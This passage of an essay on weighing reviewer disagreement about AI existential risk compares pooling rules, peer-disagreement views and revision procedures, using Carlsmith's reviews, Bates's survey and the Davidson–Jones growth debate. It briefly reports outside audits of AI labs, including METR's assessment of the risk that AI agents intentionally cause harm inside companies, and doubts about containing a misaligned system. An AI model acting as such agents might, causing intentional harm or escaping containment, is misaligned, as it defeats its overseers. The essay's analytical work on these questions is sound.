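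Adding a specialist may not add a second opinion, because Anthropic can give different sections of a report to different reviewers as long as at least one sees each section. If METR assessed automated research and SecureBio assessed biological weapons, readers would have two reviews but only one opinion on each subject, much as with John Halstead's climate report.

### Other companies and the new auditors

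METR went further in a pilot project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested internal models, examined unpublished evidence and wrote its own assessment of the risk that AI agents would intentionally cause harm inside these companies. The companies approved which unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but METR says they "had no editorial control".

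When METR reviews a company's report, the company has already chosen which claims to defend and which evidence to offer. When METR writes the assessment itself, it can ask questions a company might leave out and apply the same standard to all four companies. METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Testing at that stage can still influence a release, unlike evidence from months of public use.

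Outside checks may soon become more common. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where "super intelligence" refers broadly to AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that companies would review risks internally, outside auditors would check them, and boards would independently review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

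In December, officials and six AI companies agreed on deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, names the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each has until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the date. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies are therefore due to hire auditors before they have agreed on the standards.

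The value of an outside review depends largely on what the auditors check. Anthropic plans a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its own procedures, but this review won't judge whether its conclusions about risk are sound. A company that followed every required step could pass such a review while relying on a survey like the one METR criticised. Reviews that do judge the arguments will show how much experts disagree only if at least two auditors assess the same model separately, as the NeurIPS committees did with the same papers.

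## How should an author update on reviewers who disagree?

The reviewers' estimates could have moved Carlsmith's 5% up or down, depending on how he averaged them. The mean of their overall estimates is 17%, the median is 2.75%, and another common average is 1.3%. An author needs a reason beyond the estimates themselves to prefer one of these. The reviewers' arguments are usually a better guide, as is the difference between their answers and the answers the author expected.

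### Equal weight or better reasons

Philosophers discuss this problem in terms of *epistemic peers*, people who are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends working out in their heads each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been right equally often in the past, and neither is tired or drunk. Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own.

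Adam Elga defended this *equal weight view* in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). His best argument is that without it, people could conclude that they are better judges than their peers merely from disagreeing with them. Suppose Rosa, one of the dam reviewers, trusts her own judgement a little more than Karl's whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she would conclude that she had probably been right in most of them and was therefore the better engineer, even though she had never checked any of the answers.

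Thomas Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that equal weight ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the inspection records support a 20% chance that the dam will break. Rosa reads them properly and says 20%, while Karl misreads them and says 80%. Equal weight would move both to 50%, even though only Karl made a mistake. Kelly thinks Rosa should move less than Karl, because the records still count as evidence alongside the two opinions. And if both had misread the records and said 80%, equal weight would give them no reason to change, although the records support 20%.

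Kelly's view is hard to follow because Karl also believes he read the records properly. An author who sides with whichever argument seems better is judging their own case. But giving every reviewer equal weight is also a problem in commissioned reviews, because the author's conclusion then depends on whom the funder invited. Two more reviewers who shared Soares's opinion would raise any average of the twelve, even if they added nothing to his arguments.

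Equal weight applies only to peers, and Elga thinks that people on opposite sides of a large dispute often don't regard each other as peers. Someone who disagrees with you about abortion probably also disagrees with you about many related moral questions, so you may already doubt their judgement on the subject. Soares and Thorstad likewise disagree about much more than one percentage, so each can easily discount the other. But an author who discounts every critic for this reason won't learn from their criticism.

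Christensen also allows an exception for answers that are clearly implausible. If one friend had said that each person owed $450, more than the whole bill, the other could reasonably assume that something had gone wrong. Anonymous 2's answer on Carlsmith's last premise looks like such a case, since it was hundreds of times lower than anyone else's. Thorstad's 0.1% estimate for alignment difficulty doesn't look like one, because he had reasons for it and later published them.

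Written reviews let an author use both views. Carlsmith could examine Garfinkel's fire-exit example for himself, and how far it should move him depends on how good an argument it is. The case for equal weight is stronger when two people know the same facts but weigh them differently. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both looked at governments' response to the pandemic and drew opposite lessons for AI. An author who sides with one of them must rely mostly on their own judgement, which the disagreement gives them reason to doubt.

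### Disagreement the author expected

Learning that someone disagrees should change an estimate only to the extent that it is news. The rule that a current estimate must equal the weighted average of possible future estimates applies here too. Suppose an author who puts a risk at 5% is 80% confident that a panel will come out lower. If a higher result would move the author to 7%, a lower one should move them only to 4.5%:

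5% = (80% × 4.5%) + (20% × 7%)

If the author had thought the two results equally likely, a lower result should move them to 3%. The panel's answers are the same in both cases, but they are more surprising in the second.

Open Philanthropy approached some of Carlsmith's reviewers because it expected them to disagree with him, so their disagreement alone was weak evidence. Their reviews could still contain surprises, such as an argument Carlsmith had never considered or an estimate far more extreme than he had predicted. Agreement can also be surprising. Aschenbrenner's overall estimate was a tenth of Carlsmith's, yet he accepted Carlsmith's figure for alignment difficulty, the premise one might expect a sceptic to attack.

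This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can claim afterwards that they expected the disagreement. It also assumes that the author's first estimate already accounted for it. An author who knew that most experts would disagree but ignored them when choosing 5% still needs to adjust that estimate.

### Pooling the twelve totals

*Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities into one. The choice among pooling rules is a subject of its own, to which philosophers have devoted whole books, such as Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling*. Three rules are common in forecasting. The mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people, and the median takes the middle one. The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds together and takes the *n*th root:

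pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one expert says 10% and another says 1%. The geometric mean of their odds, 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. The ordinary mean of their probabilities is 5.5%.

The next table applies the rules to the overall estimates of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers. It counts Soares's "over 77%" as 77% and Anonymous 2's "below 0.001%" as 0.001%. The last column adds two imaginary reviewers who agree with Soares.

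| Rule | All twelve | Without the two lowest | With two more at 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17% | 20% | 25% |
| Median | 2.75% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 7.4% | 2.8% |

The mean is the right rule for someone who thinks exactly one reviewer is correct and has no idea which. Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates account for 70% of it, so differences among the optimists barely affect it. If Thorstad raised his estimate by a factor of 10,000, from 0.00002% to 0.2%, the mean would hardly change.

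The geometric mean of odds treats each estimate as a partial reading of the evidence and gives all of them equal influence on a logarithmic scale. One argument for it is that it gives the same answer whether estimates are pooled before or after updating on new evidence, which is not true of the arithmetic mean. Suppose two people put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and 50%, and then both learn something that multiplies the odds by ten. Their estimates rise to about 9% and 91%, and the arithmetic mean of these is 50%. Taking the arithmetic mean first gives 25.5%, which the same evidence raises to 77%.

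The drawback of that consistency is that one extreme answer can dominate the result. Thorstad's change from 0.00002% to 0.2% would more than double the pooled figure, from 1.3% to 2.7%. Few people can tell such small probabilities apart, so the rule depends most on the numbers that reviewers are worst at giving. The result also depends on how one reads a vague answer. If "below 0.001%" meant 0.00001%, the pooled figure would be 0.9%.

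The median avoids this problem, since it is the same whether the lowest answer is 0.1% or a billionth of that. It suits an author who suspects that some extreme answers are mistakes but trusts the middle of the group. But it discards what the outliers know, and with twelve people it depends only on the two middle answers. Here those are Tarsney's 3.5% and the 2% that both Wallace and Anonymous 1 gave.

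None of these rules accounts for errors that reviewers share or for differences in what they know. They also can't produce an answer outside the range of the estimates, even when the right answer lies there. Suppose two engineers each start at 1% and each discovers a different crack in the dam. If each crack multiplies the odds of a break by ten, each engineer will say about 9%. Someone who knows about both cracks should say about 50%, but any average of the engineers' estimates is still about 9%. This matters less for Carlsmith's reviewers, who mostly knew the same public facts, but it is another reason to ask people what they know before averaging their numbers.

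An author who gives every estimate equal weight should include their own. Adding Carlsmith's 5% as a thirteenth answer changes the mean to 16%, the median to 3.5% and the geometric mean of odds to 1.4%. He should then have more than tripled his estimate if he used the mean, or lowered it if he used either of the other two.

### Pooling before or after multiplying

An author can pool the reviewers' final answers, or pool their answers to each premise and then multiply the pooled answers. The two methods give different results, even with the same pooling rule and the same reviewers. The next table uses the nine reviewers who gave all six probabilities.

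| Rule | Pool each premise, then multiply | Multiply each person's answers, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| Mean | 5.6% | 11% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The same 54 numbers can therefore give anything from 1.2% to 11%. Only the last rule, the geometric mean (the ninth root of the nine probabilities multiplied together), gives the same answer in either order. But it has a worse fault, which is that the chances of catastrophe and of avoiding it may not add up to 100%. For the twelve overall estimates, it gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 77% chance of avoiding it. Using odds instead of probabilities fixes this, but then the answer depends on the order again.

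The medians show a version of what philosophers call the *discursive dilemma*. In the standard example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
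| *Majority* | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but both premises have majority support and the conclusion that follows from them does not. Judges B and C each have a reason to find the defendant not liable, but most of the judges reject each reason.

Taking the median of each premise also removes the doubts of Carlsmith's sceptics, because they objected to different premises. Anonymous 1 gave high-impact failures a 10% probability, but most other reviewers gave them at least 50%. Garfinkel mainly doubted that alignment would be difficult, and the median for that premise was 65%. The product of the medians is therefore higher than the typical reviewer's own answer.

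Pooling by premise makes sense if each unusual answer is a mistake that the other reviewers can correct. It also lets an author give more weight to the engineer on timelines and to the philosopher on ethics. Pooling the totals makes more sense if each sceptic has a sound objection that the others missed, since one failed premise is enough to prevent the catastrophe. It also keeps each person's answers together, which matters because they are conditional. Wallace gave 95% for high-impact failures on the assumption that APS systems had arrived, which would already have surprised him, and another reviewer may have answered the same question with a very different world in mind.

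### Bates's shuffled respondents

Some writers treat the spread between people's answers as if it were one person's uncertainty. Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six premises adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that AGI is invented. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts by picking a random respondent's answer for each premise and multiplying the six. The geometric mean of odds of these forecasts was 1.6%, and about half of them were below 3%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

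The method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of aliens when simple estimates predict many civilisations. Bates quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation. Suppose God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

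This works for a number of civilisations because the average may not match any possible universe. But an average of probabilities is itself a probability. If a coin flip decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the risk is 18% before anyone sees the coin.

In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, a reader made the same point with a bet on two coins. One coin is fair, and the other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, but nobody knows which. You win $80 if both land heads and otherwise lose $20. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, so you gain $5 per game on average and should play. If you took the geometric mean of the odds instead, you would get about 9% and wrongly refuse. The ordinary mean of Bates's imaginary forecasts was 9.65%, six times the headline figure.

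Even 9.65% may be too low, because the shuffling separates answers that came from the same reviewer. Suppose one reviewer gives each of six premises 20% and another gives each 95%. Multiplying each reviewer's answers gives 0.006% and 74%, with a mean of 37%. If a computer instead picks between the two reviewers at random for each premise, the mean falls to 3.6%. Only one simulated forecast in 64 takes all six answers from the pessimist, and most combine the answers in a way neither reviewer would accept.

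After readers raised the issue, Bates compared the imaginary forecasts, made by shuffling respondents' answers, with the respondents' own forecasts. Without shuffling, the mean was about 17% instead of 9.65%, and the geometric mean of odds was 2.3% instead of 1.6%. Bates didn't think the difference was large enough to invalidate the method. But shuffling has a similar effect on the nine Carlsmith reviewers who gave complete forecasts, lowering their mean from 11% to 5.6%. Those reviewers tended to be optimistic or pessimistic across the board. Shuffling removes that pattern, so it understates the chance that the pessimists are right about everything.

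The result also depended on a few very low answers. When Bates removed the lowest tenth of answers for each premise, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. It is unclear whether Bates also removed the highest tenth. A tiny probability for one premise lowers every imaginary forecast that includes it.

Bates had a better argument for looking at the whole distribution instead of a single average. Imagine that houses in your neighbourhood have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. You then learn that a bad electrician wired some of them, and that those have a 50% chance while the rest have 1%. You would want to find out who wired your house, because you would sell it if the chance were 50% and keep it if it were 1%. A funder might likewise want to know whether AI risk is high or low before deciding how much to give up for safety.

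The electrician is a fact about the house, but a survey shows only that people disagree. Later in the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the reader who had proposed the two-coin bet pointed out that the same 10% risk can be described as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or of 1% or 19%. To choose between them, you need to know what could make the risk higher or lower, and whether anyone can change it. If Kokotajlo and Thorstad disagree because one of them has misjudged how hard it is to control AI systems, research might settle the matter, but you can't tell from their numbers alone whether that is the reason.

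In the survey, respondents who called themselves experts put disempowerment at 76% on average, compared with 57% for all respondents. The two averages were close on most of the other premises. As in other groups, disagreement centred on whether people could contain a misaligned system, so that question is worth studying.

### What Carlsmith did

In April 2021, Carlsmith put the risk at about 5%. In a note added in May 2022, he wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The reviews came out between those dates, so they could have caused the change, but he gave no reason for it in the note. Bates looked for published probabilities from Carlsmith behind the higher figure and found none.

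Other causes are also plausible. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had objected that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen, which seemed "like an awful lot of confidence". AI also improved during that year, and Carlsmith may have thought about the question more.

The arithmetic doesn't settle whether the reviews influenced Carlsmith's new estimate either. If he had replaced each of his six probabilities with the median from the nine reviewers who gave all six, his total would have risen to 9.6%, mostly because their median for alignment difficulty was 65% and his was 40%. That is close to his new figure, but adopting the median of their totals would have lowered his estimate to 3.5%. We can't tell from the new figure alone whether he did something like the first, was persuaded by Soares, or ignored the reviews. The timing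 makes some influence possible, but there is no stronger evidence for it.

Carlsmith was much more open about his response to the superforecasters, whose median was 1%. He said he had moved only somewhat towards them, because their written arguments had not persuaded him much and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers alone on long-term questions, where their track record is weaker evidence. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did.

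These reasons are reasonable, but he also gave some for taking the superforecasters' numbers seriously. If their estimates had been higher than his, he would have raised his own or become more confident in it, so consistency required him to lower it at least a little when theirs were lower. The size of the change depended on how strongly he had expected lower estimates. He thought he would have said they were more likely than higher ones, but he had not written down a forecast. He also suspected that much of a good forecaster's skill comes from knowing how much weight to give each consideration, which may not show up in a written argument. If so, finding their arguments unpersuasive is a weaker reason to discount their numbers than it seems.

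Carlsmith at least doubled his estimate in 2022 but did not explain which premises he had reconsidered. He changed it less in response to the superforecasters and carefully explained why he resisted their view, but he described the change as "somewhat," which could mean a tenth of his estimate or a third.

### Davidson and Jones on explosive growth

The superforecasters' expectations gave Carlsmith pause, and so did those of investors and academic economists, who seemed to think AI was less likely to cause extreme economic growth than he did. His colleague Tom Davidson had written a report on that possibility, and one of the economists who reviewed it carried on a public argument with him.

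In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether the world economy might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100, about ten times its recent pace. He concluded that this was plausible but far from certain. But in a survey of growth experts, all of them were 90% confident that average growth in income per person would stay below 5%. Davidson gave them less than equal weight because they didn't specialise in such long forecasts, the survey hadn't mentioned AI or the acceleration of growth over the past 10,000 years, and nobody had asked them about unlikely outcomes. These are good reasons to doubt that the experts had considered his argument, but they don't show what the experts would have said if they had.

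The economist Benjamin Jones praised the report for its clarity and balance. He declined to give a probability but called 30% growth "very unlikely". Davidson replied, Jones answered, and Davidson replied again.

Davidson had argued from history that since growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% a year to 3%, it could do so again. Jones objected that the ratio depends heavily on a poorly known ancient growth rate. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. History firmly establishes only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed with the direction of this criticism and said he was now less inclined to lean strongly on the argument. But he imagined an economist in 1600 using the same reasoning to wrongly dismiss the possibility of 3% growth.

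Jones also conceded a point. He had calculated that 25 years of 30% growth would make people about 1,000 times richer, which would require ten times as much progress as in all of human history. Davidson pointed out that for thousands of years technology had mostly supported a larger population rather than a richer one. Jones accepted that he might have overstated the comparison, and thought a decade of 30% growth was more plausible than a century of it. Davidson agreed that such growth became less plausible the longer it had to last.

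Their main disagreement was about bottlenecks. Jones wrote that in 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Yet such progress has shrunk farming's share of the economy, because food became cheap and people spent their money on things machines don't do as well. AI might have the same effect on whatever it does best. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson repeated the calculation and got a fourfold increase.

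The difference comes down to how easily people can replace one kind of output with another, which economists measure by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is below 1, a standard model gives:

largest possible income ÷ present income = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Davidson used σ = ⅔, which gives 2² = 4. The same formula gives Jones's figure of 1.5 if σ is about 0.37. Their dispute about whether AI could transform the economy therefore includes a smaller one about the value of σ, which economists can try to measure. They didn't settle it in the exchange, although Davidson agreed that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth if AI could do only some kinds of work.

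They also disagreed about politics. Jones expected doctors, lawyers and public employees to resist being replaced. Davidson accepted that such resistance could cause significant delays, but thought that if one region allowed automation, it would soon outgrow the others, which would then follow or fall behind.

The exchange between Davidson and Jones shows which arguments each man abandoned, kept or narrowed. Carlsmith's note of May 2022 doesn't show this, but Carlsmith did give his probability before and after he updated. Davidson and Jones gave no such numbers in their exchange, so readers can't tell whether Davidson's concession about the tenfold argument halved his probability or left it almost unchanged.

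### A procedure for authors

An author can combine the strengths of both cases with fairly little work. Before sending out the report, the author should write down their own probability for each premise and predict what each reviewer will say. Had Carlsmith done this, he could have checked how much the superforecasters surprised him. The author should give the predictions to someone else for safekeeping, or they will be tempted to remember them as more accurate than they were.

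When the reviews arrive, the author should work out what kind of disagreement each one is:

- If a reviewer seems to have misread a premise, the author should ask, and leave the number alone until the reviewer answers. Leaving out Anonymous 2 raises the geometric mean of odds for Carlsmith's reviewers from 1.3% to 2.4%, so a single email could have changed that figure considerably.
- If a reviewer offers a new fact or argument, the author should judge it on its merits, however many reviewers mention it.
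- If reviewers know the same facts and weigh them differently, the author should move part of the way towards them, and further if their answers were a surprise or they have a good record on similar questions.
- If the difference is about ethics, the author should show the result under each view.

Authors have an incentive to dismiss inconvenient answers as misreadings. To guard against this, they should ask every reviewer the same clarifying question, including those who agreed. Anthropic's staff survey lacked this safeguard.

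The author should then revise each premise separately and multiply again. Here is how it might look for the author of the dam report.

| Premise | Author before | Predicted median | Actual median | Reason for the difference | Author after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood reaches the top | 60% | 60% | 30% | Two reviewers cite rainfall records the author had not seen | 40% |
| The dam breaks, given the flood | 20% | 10% | 10% | Reviewers trust old concrete more, as expected | 20% |
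| The water arrives before everyone has left | 40% | 40% | 80% | Reviewers counted a campsite outside the town | 40% |
| All three | 4.8% | | | | 3.2% |

The reviewers trust the concrete more than the author does, but the author had predicted exactly this and already allowed for it, so the estimate stays the same. The campsite leads the author to write a clearer definition and ask the reviewers a new question. Only the rainfall records change the estimate.

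The author can compare the new total with the reviewers' totals, because revising one premise at a time can hide a general optimism or pessimism that affects them all. If nearly every reviewer's total is still far below the author's, and the author can't find which premise is responsible, that is a reason to lower the total a little further.

Finally, the author should publish the old and new numbers with a sentence on each premise, whether or not it changed. For Carlsmith, this would have meant six short lines in May 2022. This takes some courage, because readers may think less of an author whose estimate doubles in a year. But reviewers have more reason to be careful when they can see what their reviews changed, and the next author can learn which kinds of criticism tend to matter.
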